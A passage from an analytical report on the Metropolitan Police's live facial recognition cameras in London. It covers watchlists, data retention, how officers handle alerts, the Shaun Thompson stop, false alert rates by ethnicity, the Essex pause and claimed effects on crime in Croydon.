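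Watchlists elsewhere vary in size between deployments. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) records 9,233 entries on the list for the city centre on 12 December 2025 and 2,734 on the list for a suburban shopping precinct the next day.

A common core does not break the Met's policy, because people wanted by the courts qualify for every kind of deployment, wherever in London it takes place. It is also reasonable to list them everywhere, particularly in the West End, where people come from all over the city. Even in Croydon, a much more local place, 39% of the offences linked to the pilot's arrests had happened elsewhere. But the lists seem to be nearly the same across London on any given day, so "bespoke" overstates how far they are tailored to each deployment.

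The available record does not break the watchlists down by category. Arrest figures are the nearest substitute. Of 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, 549 were of people wanted by the courts and 347 of people wanted by the Met, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*. These figures are a poor guide to how many supervised offenders are on the lists, because officers usually have no reason to arrest people who are obeying their conditions.

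### How long the Met keeps the data

The face template of a passer-by who causes no alert is deleted at once, but the ordinary video can be kept for up to 31 days, according to the judges, Holgate and Farbey, with some exceptions that did not matter to the case. They described faces being blurred in the video that officers watch live, so it is less clear whether the stored recording is blurred too. If it is not, the police could in principle take a face from it for a retrospective search, as they can with other CCTV.

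During the trials, the Met kept pictures of matched faces for 30 days, according to its 2018 *Privacy impact assessment*. The current period for alerts is uncertain, but it is probably still about a month, the same as for the video. An arrest also creates ordinary police records, which are kept much longer than anything in the LFR system.

The Met said in June that it deleted each watchlist immediately after the deployment, though its policy allows up to 24 hours. This removes only the copy made for the deployment. The photographs and the reasons for listing people stay in police databases, and officers can use them to build another watchlist the next morning.

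Quick deletion means a thief or hacker who got into the LFR system between deployments should find no watchlist there. It also makes the lists hard to scrutinise, as the Chinatown request showed. The Met could keep a count of people by age group and category without keeping names or faces.

The judges Holgate and Farbey recorded the deletion rules, which neither side disputed, but did not test whether the system follows them. They also noted that nobody in the case had suggested that the policy broke data protection law. In an earlier case about South Wales Police, the Court of Appeal called the automatic deletion of unmatched people's data "crucial", but it did not inspect the software either. The National Physical Laboratory measured how well NeoFace recognises faces, not whether the data is deleted. An engineer with access to the Met's servers could check the deletion fairly easily, and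 the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, has the power to carry out such an audit. Without such an audit, the public has to rely mainly on the Met's word that the data is deleted.

### What changes with static cameras

Staff monitored the Croydon cameras remotely, so the video had to travel over a network. This gives the Met another connection to secure and another place where people can watch the video. In its June announcement, the Met did not say which network carries the video, where the matching takes place or who can see the feeds.

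In a 2024 answer to an information request, the Metropolitan Police wrote that it "doesn't own Live Facial Recognition cameras". The force did not identify the owner or explain the statement, though it may have meant that it leases the cameras. At the time, it had not yet put any on lampposts. Garbett names Axis, a Swedish subsidiary of Canon, as the manufacturer of the Met's LFR cameras.

Ownership matters more in the West End because other organisations may help provide the system. Westminster City Council is expanding its own CCTV, and Sargent, its cabinet member for enforcement, spoke in June of "new partnership approaches to live facial recognition". New West End Company is spending £23 million of its member businesses' money on security over five years and has discussed funding for the cameras. The Met has not announced that either will have access to the video, the alerts or the watchlist.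 Paying for a camera would not by itself entitle a business group to see its footage.

The council could be more involved in handling the data if its network carried the video, though encryption could prevent its staff from watching. Data protection law would probably require a contract limiting what the council could do. The Met's policy is also written for "a dedicated CCTV system", which suggests separate cameras, so the force would probably have to revise it before adding face matching to the council's existing ones. Holgate and Farbey declined to consider the consequences of permanent cameras or of a link to CCTV because that would have been speculation, so their judgment is not an outside check on this part of the system.

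## What officers do when the system raises an alert

When a passer-by looks similar enough to someone on the watchlist, officers get an alert with two pictures: the face from the street and the watchlist photograph. Everyone else's face stays blurred. Under the Met's policy, which Holgate and Farbey quoted in their judgment, an LFR operator watches the live video, checks that the system is working and supports the engagement officers, who have special training and deal with the people the system picks out.

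An engagement officer compares the pictures and decides whether they plausibly show the same person, a step the College of Policing calls adjudication. The officer must consider whether something about the person, the equipment or the surroundings, such as a shadow across the eyes, could have caused a wrong match. If the match still looks plausible, the officer decides whether to approach the person, and only then whether to take any further action. The UK government described the same sequence to Parliament.

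The policy forbids officers to approach someone automatically after an alert, but its "general expectation" is that they will speak to the person once they have assessed the match and any risk, such as a weapon. This limits their freedom to ignore an alert, and an officer who is unsure will probably speak to the person.

Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes two alerts at a van deployment in Victoria, central London, in May that year. The first went to an officer in the control van. Local officers then approached a man, questioned him briefly and let him go. Police later said he was on the watchlist because of court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant. About half an hour later, after the second alert, two officers stopped another man and held him in handcuffs at the roadside until a police van came to take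 him into custody.

Officers do not speak to everyone the system flags. Computer Weekly reported that the system raised 11 alerts at Oxford Circus on 28 January 2022, and that officers stopped seven people and arrested four. When the Met returned that July, the system raised four alerts, but officers made only three stops because they could not find the fourth person in the crowd. December crowds on Oxford Street may often cause the same problem.

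### What an officer may ask or require

Police in England and Wales may ask anyone in the street who they are and what they are doing, but the person can usually decline to answer and walk away. To search or arrest someone, an officer normally needs reasonable grounds to suspect that person. A court warrant allows police to arrest the person it names, so the officer mainly has to establish whether the person they have stopped is the one named.

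Under Met policy, an alert alone should not be enough for an arrest, a search or detention. Officers should make further enquiries first, for example by asking for identification or checking police records. According to Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion*, the academics Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li argued in a September 2025 paper that an alert alone does not amount to reasonable suspicion, so the person has no legal duty to cooperate when officers first approach.

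The policy makes an exception for a "non-compliant subject". Officers who honestly believe they must arrest or detain the person before checking further may do so, but must then make the checks as soon as they reasonably can. This could cause trouble for someone who exercises their right to walk away from a voluntary conversation, because an officer who thinks they are wanted may treat it as an attempt to escape. The officer would still need reasonable grounds, because the Met's policy cannot lower the legal standard.

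Police can take fingerprints in the street without consent only if they reasonably suspect the person of an offence and either cannot readily find out the person's name or have reason to doubt the name they were given. Someone who gives a believable name and shows identification should therefore not normally have to provide fingerprints.

### People who turn away or cover their faces

The Met's policy requires signs, or something equivalent, outside the area where the cameras can recognise faces, so people who notice them in time can take another route. The passages on alerts that the judges quoted deal only with people the system has matched. If an alert is not sufficient grounds to detain someone, turning away from a camera can hardly be sufficient.

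Before its West End trial in December 2018, the Met said that officers would not regard people as suspicious just for declining to be scanned. The following month, police in London stopped a man because he had covered his face to avoid being scanned, according to Big Brother Watch's *Stop facial recognition*. Officers surrounded him, and when he protested they gave him a £90 penalty for disorderly behaviour. In February 2019, a Computer Weekly reporter saw police in Romford, in east London, stop two people for covering their faces near the LFR van.

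These incidents happened during the trials, under earlier rules, so they are weak evidence of what officers do now. Police have a separate power to make people uncover their faces, but only where a senior officer has authorised it for a particular area and a limited time. Without that authorisation, a shopper in the West End can keep a scarf over her face.

### Moving the operator off the street

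In the older arrangement, up to six cameras fed a single control centre inside the van, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Self assessment tool*. The operator was close to the officers who made the stops. In Croydon, staff watched the video from elsewhere.

This moves the operator, but formally the engagement officer still has to judge the match. The Met has not explained in detail how the two now work together. If every alert goes straight to the officers in the street, the operator mostly keeps the system running and helps them find people. If the operator discards poor matches first, much of the checking happens remotely, and officers may come to assume that any alert they receive has already been checked.

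Checking a match remotely could be better or worse than checking it on the street. An operator at a desk can compare two photographs on a large screen without having to watch a crowd. An officer on the pavement has very little time, because someone walking at a normal pace covers about 40 metres in half a minute, but the officer can see the actual person from several angles. The safest arrangement would probably be for both to judge the match separately before anyone approaches, and for the officer to look again when face to face.

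Under the policy, the silver commander, who is the officer in tactical charge, can suspend or end a deployment at any time. If several alerts in a row were wrong, a remote operator might notice first and would need to reach the commander quickly.

### The stop of Shaun Thompson

On 23 February 2024, Shaun Thompson walked past an LFR deployment near London Bridge station. Thompson, a Black Londoner, was on his way home from a shift in Croydon with Street Fathers, a volunteer group that tries to protect young people from violence. The software matched him with a photograph of his brother, and police stopped him. His brother was wanted on a court warrant for breaking his bail conditions. He was on bail over an allegation that he had caused Thompson grievous bodily harm.

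In the BBC's *'Facial recognition tech mistook me for wanted man'*, Thompson said that officers approached him and told him he was wanted. When he asked what for, they replied, "that's what we're here to find out". If he remembers this correctly, the officers either did not know why his brother was on the list or did not want to say. They asked for his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him when he refused.

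Thompson said officers let him go after about 30 minutes, once he had shown them a photograph of his passport on his phone. They also looked at his brother's record on the Police National Computer. They did not arrest Thompson, although People of Color in Tech called it an arrest in the headline *Black Activist Brings Legal Challenge To Police After False Facial Recognition Arrest* (2024).

The officers doubted the match, according to Holgate and Farbey, but they still questioned Thompson and made him prove who he was. "They knew the computer had got it wrong," Thompson said in a statement in Big Brother Watch's *Met police face major legal challenge over use of live facial recognition*. The software's mistake was understandable, since brothers often look alike. The officers' conduct is harder to defend, because they had the man in front of them, reasons to doubt the match and a quick way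 to check it.

The Met told the BBC it could not comment fully during the legal proceedings, but was confident that its use of LFR was lawful and had "rigorous checks and balances". In December 2024, Thompson agreed to withdraw the part of his claim about the day of the stop in return for a settlement payment. He continued to challenge the Met's new policy, but lost in April 2026.

Three weeks after the stop, the Met decided to review its LFR policy, and it replaced the policy that September. It also raised the threshold from 0.60 to 0.62 for part of July 2024 and has used 0.64 since 25 July. The higher threshold might have prevented the alert, but nobody can tell without knowing the similarity score the software gave the two brothers.

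The phone app the Met is trying out for operator-initiated facial recognition may not help much in a case like Thompson's, because a second face search could easily match him with his brother again. A passport or fingerprint check is better because it does not depend on a resemblance. Fingerprints would also have cleared him, but he would have had to give the police more biometric data to correct their mistake.

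### Whether officers check the match or defer to the software

The best direct evidence comes from the Met's trials. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, then at the University of Essex, watched six of them in 2018 and 2019, including one in Soho, and published the first independent review in July 2019. They went into the control rooms and followed what happened after each match. They could assess 42 matches. Officers rejected 16 of these as not credible and lost four of the matched people in the crowd. They stopped the other 22 people, and identity checks showed that the system had misidentified 14 of them.

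Officers rejected 16 matches, more than a third of the total. If all 16 were wrong, the system made at least 30 errors, and officers caught only about half of them before approaching anyone. Fussey and Murray described a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers tended to act on a match even when the person was not the one on the watchlist. The software was older and the deployments were experimental, so the numbers are weak evidence of how often officers stop the wrong person today. Officers could easily still have this habit with better software, particularly if they see so few false alerts that they stop expecting them.

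Fussey, Davies and Innes (2021), in *‘Assisted’ facial recognition and the reinvention of suspicion and discretion*, drew on observations from the London and South Wales trials. They argued that LFR changes where suspicion begins. Instead of recognising a wanted man in the street herself, an officer interprets and acts on a match the computer suggests. They called this "framing and priming". An officer who has just received an alert already has a reason to see a likeness.

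They also argued that watchlists made from custody photographs direct attention to "the usual suspects", people who are already in police records. The suspicion is "bureaucratic" because it comes from being in a category on a list, not from anything an officer has seen the person do. This is partly true of any list of wanted people, such as a sheet of photographs at a police station, but an officer can remember only a few of those faces, while the Met's software checks each passer-by against the whole watchlist.

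The priming explanation is plausible, since comparing photographs of two strangers is hard even for trained people. Observation alone cannot show how large the effect is, because researchers would need to know how the same officers would have judged the same pairs of pictures without an alert. Yeung and Li's 2025 paper is more recent, but it compares police trials in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice between 2016 and 2020, so it is not evidence of how officers treat alerts today.

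In 2021, Fussey, Murray and the criminologist Amy Stevens warned a House of Lords committee that officers could defer to the software so much that human decisions became automated in practice. They wanted police to monitor how often, and in what circumstances, officers decided against the system's advice. The High Court judgment contains a little of that information. From 1 January to 10 October 2025, the Met recorded 12 false alerts, four of which led to no contact with the person. Officers therefore dismissed at most a third of the false alerts on sight, and perhaps fewer, because some of the four people may have disappeared into the crowd.

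This share is lower than in the trials, but officers have not necessarily become less careful. At a higher threshold, false alerts tend to involve people who closely resemble someone on the list, and approaching them is reasonable if the officer asks politely and lets them go quickly. The figure also excludes correct matches that officers wrongly rejected, which the Met would often be unable to discover.

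The Met says that people remain in charge. When he announced the West End cameras, Rowley said the technology was "supporting officers – not replacing them", according to Computer Weekly. Lindsey Chiswick, the Met's lead on LFR, told Reuters that no false alert had ever led to an arrest. If she is right, officers have so far caught every known mistake before making an arrest, which is good evidence that they do not follow the software blindly.

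Madeleine Stone of Big Brother Watch disagrees with Rowley. She told the BBC that the Met was replacing officers who might know their community "with an algorithm and a camera". Rowley's claim accurately describes who works on a deployment, since the cameras are of little use without officers nearby. But an officer who is present can still rely too heavily on an alert. Chiswick's point about arrests does not rule this out, because Thompson was never arrested and still had to spend about half an hour proving that he was not his brother.

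The Met could test this fairly cheaply in training exercises by mixing pairs of pictures of different people in with real matches and counting how often officers chose to make a stop. It could also show some of the same pairs without an alert to measure how much the alert itself influenced them.

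## How often the system is wrong, and about whom

The Metropolitan Police reported one false alert in Croydon among more than 470,000 people who walked past the cameras. The force said officers spoke to the person briefly, realised the alert was wrong and let them go.

That is a false alert rate of about 0.0002%. Police normally calculate this rate by dividing false alerts by faces scanned, so it measures how likely the cameras are to pick out a passer-by by mistake. An officer who has just received an alert needs a different number, the share of alerts that are wrong. The Met's deployment record shows that in the 12 deployments in the second half of the pilot, from January to March 2026, the cameras scanned about 262,000 faces and raised 161 alerts, including the false one, on 9 January. About 0.6% of alerts were therefore wrong, some 1,600 times the rate per face for the same deployments.

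The two rates can differ even more than this. If 100,000 people walk past and the system correctly flags the one who is wanted but also raises ten false alerts, the false alert rate per face is only 0.01%, yet ten of the 11 alerts are wrong. The Met's early results were similar. The local news site South East Londoner puts the share of false alerts at 87.5% in 2020 and 0.56% in 2025. The 2020 figure equals seven false alerts out of eight, so it probably comes from very few alerts.

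### How much a single false alert can show

One false alert is very little to base a rate on. If the true rate in Croydon had been high enough to produce three false alerts on average, the chance of seeing one or none would still have been about one in five.

Statisticians usually describe rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution. If a crowd of a given size produces λ false alerts on average, the chance of exactly k is:

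e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

A 95% interval contains the values of λ, the expected number of false alerts, that fit reasonably well with what happened. At the bottom of the interval, the chance of one or more false alerts is 2.5%, so 1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025 and λ ≈ 0.025. At the top, the chance of one or none is 2.5%, so e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.025 and λ ≈ 5.6. Dividing these values by 470,000 people gives a false alert rate between roughly 1 in 19 million and 1 in 84,000.

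The rest of the Met's record narrows this uncertainty a lot. Up to 16 October 2026, the Metropolitan Police listed 17 confirmed false alerts among about 4.65 million faces and 2,880 alerts across London, or about 1 in 270,000 faces and 1 in 170 alerts. The same method gives an interval from 1 in 470,000 faces to 1 in 170,000. Croydon's result looks slightly better than the citywide rate, but the difference could easily be luck.

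Of these deployments, 23 were in or around the West End, at places such as Oxford Circus, Tottenham Court Road and Leicester Square. They scanned about 710,000 faces and raised about 180 alerts, none of which was confirmed as false. At the citywide rate, there would have been two or three false alerts, and the chance of having none would be about 7%, so their absence is only weak evidence that the system is more accurate there. If static cameras in the West End scanned 100,000 faces a day and raised false alerts at the citywide rate, there would be one about every three days.

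The number of faces in the record is an estimate. For 15 of the 16 January deployments outside Croydon, the count is a multiple of 15, probably because staff counted people in short samples and multiplied. The Met also classes about 50 alerts as true but "unconfirmed", presumably because officers lost the person or never established who they were. Most of these were probably right, since nearly all the alerts officers checked were, but if all of them were wrong, the false alert rate would be about 1 in 70,000 faces. One alert at Marble Arch in August has no classification.

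In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, Rowley put the 2025 total at 12 false alerts among more than three million faces. That total matches the High Court's count up to 10 October, so either the Met had no more false alerts that year or Rowley's figure leaves out the last 12 weeks.

### Wanted people the cameras miss

These figures leave out people on the watchlist who walk past unrecognised, because nobody knows they were there. From January to March, the cameras in Croydon raised 160 alerts that the Met counts as true. In the NPL's test, NeoFace recognised 79% of people on the watchlist at 0.64, the threshold the Met now uses. If it did equally well in Croydon, about 200 people on the watchlist walked past and the cameras missed about 40 of them. If it recognised only half, the cameras missed 160.

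Police could measure how often the system misses people on the watchlist by adding volunteers to the list and sending them past the cameras during ordinary deployments. Without such tests, the Met reports false alerts but cannot count the people the system misses, so the published figures make a high threshold look better than a low one.

### Why the laboratory's rate was so much higher

The NPL's 2022 test still provides most of the evidence about NeoFace's errors. Its participants included police cadets as young as 12, roughly equal numbers of men and women, and enough Asian, Black and white people to compare the groups. The software had already improved a great deal by then. According to Mansfield, an earlier version had recognised about 72% of people and falsely matched about 1 in 1,000, with watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000 images.

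The Met's lists in Croydon had about 17,000 images. For a list that long, Mansfield's result at a threshold of 0.60 with the looser settings gives a false alert rate of about 1 in 3,500, or around 135 false alerts over the pilot, whereas the Met reported one.

Most of the gap very likely comes from the Met's higher threshold of 0.64, at which the test produced no false alerts. Applying the Poisson method to that result and scaling it to Croydon gives a range of zero to about 40 false alerts. The pilot's result falls within that range, but the range is too wide for a close prediction.

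Smaller differences may have contributed. The Met's count of people in Croydon probably includes many whose faces the camera never captured clearly, while the NPL told participants not to look down at their phones. The test's watchlist, unlike a real one, had equal numbers of images of men and women, and of Asian, Black and white people. The Met may also have updated the software.

### False alerts by sex and ethnicity

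The table shows how many of Mansfield's participants set off at least one false alert at the stricter settings, using the list of 178,000 images.

| Threshold | Women | Men | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 16 | 17 | 8 | 22 | 3 |
| Share of all walks | 51% | 49% | 26% | 29% | 45% |

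Women and men triggered false alerts about equally often. Black participants triggered far more than their share of false alerts at the two lowest thresholds, and this is very unlikely to be due to chance. At thresholds of 0.60 and above, Mansfield found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups and judged the system "equitable".

In the study, a system counts as equitable if the groups have the same results, if the difference between them is not statistically significant, or if it is too small to matter in practice. The second condition is easy to meet when there are few errors. With the looser settings at 0.60, seven participants had false alerts, and none was white. If everyone had faced the same risk, the chance of that would have been 0.55^7, or about 1.5%. This calculation makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because it tests a pattern picked out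 after seeing the results. But the same pattern appears clearly at lower thresholds, so the lack of statistical significance at 0.60 is a poor reason to think it disappears there.

Mansfield also estimated false alert rates for a list of 10,000 images with the ethnic mix of the Met's arrests. At a threshold of 0.60, the rate was about 1 in 4,300 for Black men, 1 in 4,600 for Asian men and 1 in 4,700 for Black women. For white people and Asian women it was below 1 in 10,000.

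Among people on the list, the software recognised Black women on 83% of walks and everyone else on 90%. A gap this large would arise by chance 5.1% of the time, just above the 5% cut-off for statistical significance. The recognition rate rose with age, from 84% for people under 21 to 93% for those over 42, but most of the youngest participants were cadets who came on the most crowded day, so age may not be the main cause.

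### The pause in Essex

Essex Police paused its use of live facial recognition after University of Cambridge researchers found that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black people than people from other ethnic groups. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the Information Commissioner's Office revealed the pause. The researchers had recruited nearly 200 people to test the system during a real deployment. The local radio station Vibe 107.6 reported in *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras* that the system correctly identified only around half of those on the watchlist.

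Essex described the problem as possible bias in the "positive identification rate", meaning how often the system recognises people who are on the list. If that rate is higher for Black people, police would catch a larger share of the wanted Black people who walk past than of the wanted white people, so enforcement would be uneven even if every alert were correct. A higher rate does not put innocent passers-by at greater risk, though many readers of the headlines probably assumed that the system was wrongly flagging innocent Black people.

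Essex uses Corsight's software, so the result is not direct evidence about the Met's NeoFace. In the National Physical Laboratory's 2026 test of Corsight, the software recognised 91% of Black participants, 91% of Asian participants and 88% of white participants at a threshold of 55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At a threshold of 40, it recognised 97% of Black participants and 94% of white participants, and the variation between ethnic groups was statistically significant. Part of that variation may come from the venue, since more Black participants attended the Piccadilly Circus deployment, where Corsight worked best.

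Gadget Review's *Essex Police Pauses Facial Recognition Over Racial Bias Concerns* presents the Cambridge and NPL studies as conflicting, and wrongly attributes this partly to the NPL's "standardized laboratory conditions". The NPL used video from real streets, and at low thresholds it found a difference in the same direction as Cambridge. The studies differ more in how many people the software recognised, which was around half in Essex and 89% in the NPL's test at a threshold of 55. Different settings, software versions or watchlist photographs could each explain some of that gap. A force that plans a deployment using the higher figure may recognise fewer people than it expects.

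Corsight's false alert rate also differed between demographic groups. The NPL estimated a rate of about 1 in 375 for Black women at a threshold of 50 with 18,000 images on the list. It judged that setting not equitable because the College of Policing suggests that the rate should be below 1 in 1,000 in most situations. It judged the software equitable at 55, but there were only seven false alerts at that threshold, from three people. There were no false alerts above 61.

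Essex Police said it believed a software update had corrected the bias. On 20 March 2026, Big Brother Watch's *BBC* (2026), a summary of BBC coverage, described the force as "set to resume" deployments after revising its policies. This report cannot confirm when the vans went out again.

Big Brother Watch complained that Essex Police had scanned 2.5 million people before the findings came out, and that the force had apparently taken the company's claims at face value. The force's equality assessment (Essex Police, 2026) partly supports this. Its evidence includes a US government test that the supplier provided during procurement, but also the Cambridge study and an internal review of a false alert on 19 October 2024. The force did therefore look for problems, though at least some of that work came after it had started using the system.

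### Ten false alerts, eight of them about Black people

The Met counted ten false alerts from more than three million faces in its annual report for September 2024 to September 2025. The report gives a total of 2,077 alerts (Jacques, 2025, *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*), so about one alert in 200 was false. Officers did not stop four of the ten people and spoke to each of the other six for less than five minutes, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*.

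Eight of the ten people falsely flagged were Black. In the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, the Met said that this was "based on a very small sample size" and that no demographic imbalance was statistically significant. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch called the 80% share "disturbing". In the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026), Garbett says more broadly that LFR disproportionately affects Black and brown communities.

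Ten cases are few, but they can still show something if the pattern is strong enough. Suppose the software is equally likely to make a mistake about anyone, and call the share of scanned faces that belong to Black people q. The chance that at least eight of ten false alerts involve Black people is:

45q⁸(1 − q)² + 10q⁹(1 − q) + q¹⁰

In the 2021 census, about 13.5% of Londoners were Black. Using that value for q gives a chance of about 1 in 260,000. The Met often sends its cameras to areas with larger Black populations, so the true q is probably higher. But even Lewisham, the borough with the highest share, was only about 27% Black, which gives a chance of about 1 in 1,400. The chance reaches the usual 5% threshold only when q is nearly half.

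A simple test therefore seems to contradict the Met's statement that the imbalance is not significant. The Met may have compared the groups in another way, or used an estimate of who walked past that it has not explained. People in a shopping street are not a representative sample of the borough's residents, but Black people are unlikely to have made up half of all the faces scanned in London.

Some critics point to the watchlist. If Black people are over-represented on it, a Black passer-by has more chances of resembling someone. This is true, but the effect is smaller than it sounds, because white passers-by also have many white faces on the list to resemble. Take an invented example in which false matches happen only within an ethnic group and equally often in each:

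- Black people are 20% of passers-by and 35% of the list.
- White people are 50% of passers-by and 45% of the list.
- Everyone else, treated as one group, is 30% of passers-by and 20% of the list.

Black people's share of the false alerts would be 0.20 × 0.35 ÷ (0.20 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.45 + 0.30 × 0.20), or about 20%, the same as their share of the crowd. If the software treated all faces alike, their share of false alerts would reach 80% only if the list were overwhelmingly Black.

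The most likely explanation is that NeoFace, even at 0.64, still confuses Black people with one another more often than it confuses white people with one another. Mansfield's test found this difference at lower thresholds. Its 4,000 walks were too few to reveal one at 0.64, but millions of passers-by can be enough. The size of the difference is very uncertain. If a fifth of the faces belonged to Black people, the ten cases would put their risk at about 16 times everyone else's, with a 95% interval from about three times to more than 150.

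The risk to any one person is small. On the same assumption, a Black passer-by had about a 1 in 75,000 chance of a false alert, compared with 1 in 1.2 million for other people. A Black person who walks through a camera zone every working day would face that risk hundreds of times a year, though the risk probably varies a great deal from face to face.

More data could settle much of this fairly soon. The Met's 2026 record lists 17 more false alerts but does not give the ethnicity, sex or age of the people involved. If the Met published those details, along with an estimate of the make-up of the crowds, there would be nearly three times as many cases to analyse.

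### Where the figure of 9.9% comes from

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) found a false match rate of 9.9% for Black women in Cognitec software, which police use for retrospective facial recognition on the Police National Database. The figure sometimes comes up in arguments about facial recognition, but it does not apply to the Met's LFR cameras, which use another company's software.

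The NPL searched about 180,000 images for people who were not among them. With a threshold of 0.8, Cognitec's software wrongly returned at least one candidate in 9.9% of searches for Black women, 0.4% for Black men, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. At 0.9 it returned no false matches. Cognitec's thresholds are on a different scale from NeoFace's.

These differences are very large, but they do not mean that police wrongly stop one Black woman in ten, because a person reviews the candidates before anyone acts on them. The errors also affect different people. A wrong search result points investigators towards someone whose photograph is already in the database, while a false LFR alert sends officers to a passer-by. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* says that ministers asked the police inspectorate to examine the issue.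 The Home Office also says that the NPL has since tested an algorithm for a new national retrospective search service.

Corsight's live facial recognition software falsely matched Black women on 10.2% of their walks past the camera in the National Physical Laboratory's 2026 test, but the test used a threshold of 40 and a watchlist ten times as long as a typical one in London.

The NPL tested NeoFace, Cognitec and Corsight on essentially the same 400 or so people, so the similar results are not independent. At a NeoFace threshold of 0.62, the only person with false alerts was a Black woman in her twenties. At a Corsight threshold of 60, the only person with false alerts was also a Black woman in her twenties, and it could well be the same woman.

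### Wrongful arrests

The Met claims that no false LFR alert has ever led to an arrest. That seems to conflict with a statement about Croydon by Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch, who said facial recognition elsewhere in London had led to "false arrests and even someone being wrongly hauled into court".

Hurfurt's statement and the Metropolitan Police's claim can both be true. Hurfurt referred to facial recognition in general, which includes retrospective searches, and did not specify which kind was involved. A retrospective search is the more likely cause of these London cases. Police may arrest someone days later because a face in a recording resembled an old photograph. The Met says that a person always reviews such a match, but that person may have only two pictures to compare. But the technology used in these cases has not been established, so they are not good evidence against the Met's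 claim. Shaun Thompson's case is not a counterexample either, because officers did not arrest him.

The Met's claim covers only mistakes about identity. If the system correctly recognises a woman whose warrant a court has withdrawn, and officers arrest her because their records are out of date, the Met would presumably count the alert as true.

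## What the cameras have done about crime

The Met's main evidence for static cameras is the six-month Croydon pilot. Officers made 173 arrests in 24 deployments on the high street, or about seven per deployment. About 470,000 people walked past the cameras, so there was roughly one arrest for every 2,700 people.

The Metropolitan Police also described this as one arrest every 35 minutes, which implies that the cameras were live for about 101 hours. That is a little over four hours per deployment, and slightly more than 2% of the six months.

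Some press reports say the Croydon pilot ended in May 2026, but the Met's figures stop in March. The force published its results in May, and Police Professional's *MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot* (2026) covered them on the 13th. The Met has also kept using the cameras in Croydon for ordinary deployments, which probably added to the confusion.

The pace of arrests hardly changed during the pilot, which suggests that officers were not running out of wanted people to find. The Metropolitan Police's January release, *100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon*, reports more than 100 arrests in the first 13 deployments, or one every 34 minutes.

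According to the same release, officers were locating wanted people more than 50% faster than with vans. Other figures roughly support this. Going by Garbett's borough totals, the Met had run about 40 van deployments in Croydon by the end of 2025, and they produced at most about 150 arrests from the start of 2024, or about four per deployment. The improvement may not be due to the lamppost cameras, since the watchlists were also growing. Wanted people may also spot a van more easily than a lamppost camera and turn back. If that explains the difference, the static cameras may deter fewer people than the vans.

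### Who officers arrested

The Met has given only a partial breakdown of the Croydon arrests. In the first three months, a third were for offences that police class as violence against women and girls, such as strangulation and sexual assault. Others were for burglary, carrying an offensive weapon or recall to prison. Over the whole pilot, 37 arrests were for breaking conditions set by a court, about a fifth of the 173 arrests if the Met included them in that total.

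The cases vary widely in seriousness. One man was wanted for a rape in Croydon in November. Another had broken the conditions of his electronic tag in a case of strangulation and assaults on an emergency worker, and was later jailed for 18 months. The Met's lead example was a 36-year-old woman who had missed a court date for an assault in 2004, when she was probably 15, as Garbett pointed out.

Across London, over a quarter of the 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025 involved violence against women and girls, according to the Metropolitan Police. Garbett found from the Met's annual report that theft and related offences were the most common reason for arrest, followed by breaches of court orders and bail. The report listed no arrests for terrorism. The Met's Lindsey Chiswick has called the people arrested "dangerous offenders", though that describes some of them much better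 than others.

Many correct alerts lead to no arrest. From January to March 2026, the Croydon cameras raised 160 alerts that the Met counts as true, but officers made at most about 80 arrests. Across London in 2025, officers arrested 1,130 people and, by Garbett's count, stopped another 925 without taking further action. Most of the 925 were probably on the watchlist for a reason other than arrest. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, for example, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three breaking their conditions.

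Police later charged or cautioned a little over three quarters of the people they arrested, both in Croydon and across London. In Croydon, the figure was 193 of 249 people between the start of 2024 and January 2026, including arrests from vans. Across London, it was 773 of roughly the first 1,000 people arrested, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Arrest landmark for Met officers using Live Facial Recognition*.

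These figures are not conviction rates, because some charges do not lead to convictions. Many people wanted by the courts had already been charged before a camera identified them, so it is unclear what the Met is counting in their cases. The Met publicises individual prison sentences but has given no total for convictions.

### The fall in crime

The Met said crime "in the area" fell by 10.5% during the pilot compared with the same period a year earlier, and that violence against women and girls fell by 21%. Rowley cited both falls in June when he announced the West End cameras.

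The force did not define the area. In January it had reported a 12% fall in Fairfield Ward, which covers Croydon town centre, so the later figure may be for the same ward. It also did not list the offences included, though in January it mentioned retail crime, violence and sexual offences.

It also gave percentages without the number of offences. A 21% fall could easily happen by chance if offences fell from 100 to 79, but not if they fell from 1,000 to 790.

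Even if violence against women and girls did fall, the cameras may not have caused it. Police Professional noted that the Met offered no evidence directly linking the fall to live facial recognition. Much of this violence happens in homes, where a street camera can help only if it leads police to the offender.

The year before the pilot was also a poor baseline because the Met had already used LFR vans in Croydon. It chose the town partly because those deployments had gone well. The comparison is therefore partly between two ways of using LFR.

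The other reason for choosing Croydon was that it was a crime hotspot. Places picked for unusually high crime tend to have less of it later, whatever the police do, because part of the peak was temporary.

Crime may also have been falling elsewhere. In January 2026 Rowley named LFR as one reason for London's record low homicide rate (Campbell-Lange, *Commissioner hails cut in homicide rate and use of ‘facial recognition’*). He also said the Met was arresting 1,000 more offenders each month. LFR produced about 80 arrests a month in the year to September 2025, so at least 90% of that increase must have come from other police work.

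### What a fair comparison would need

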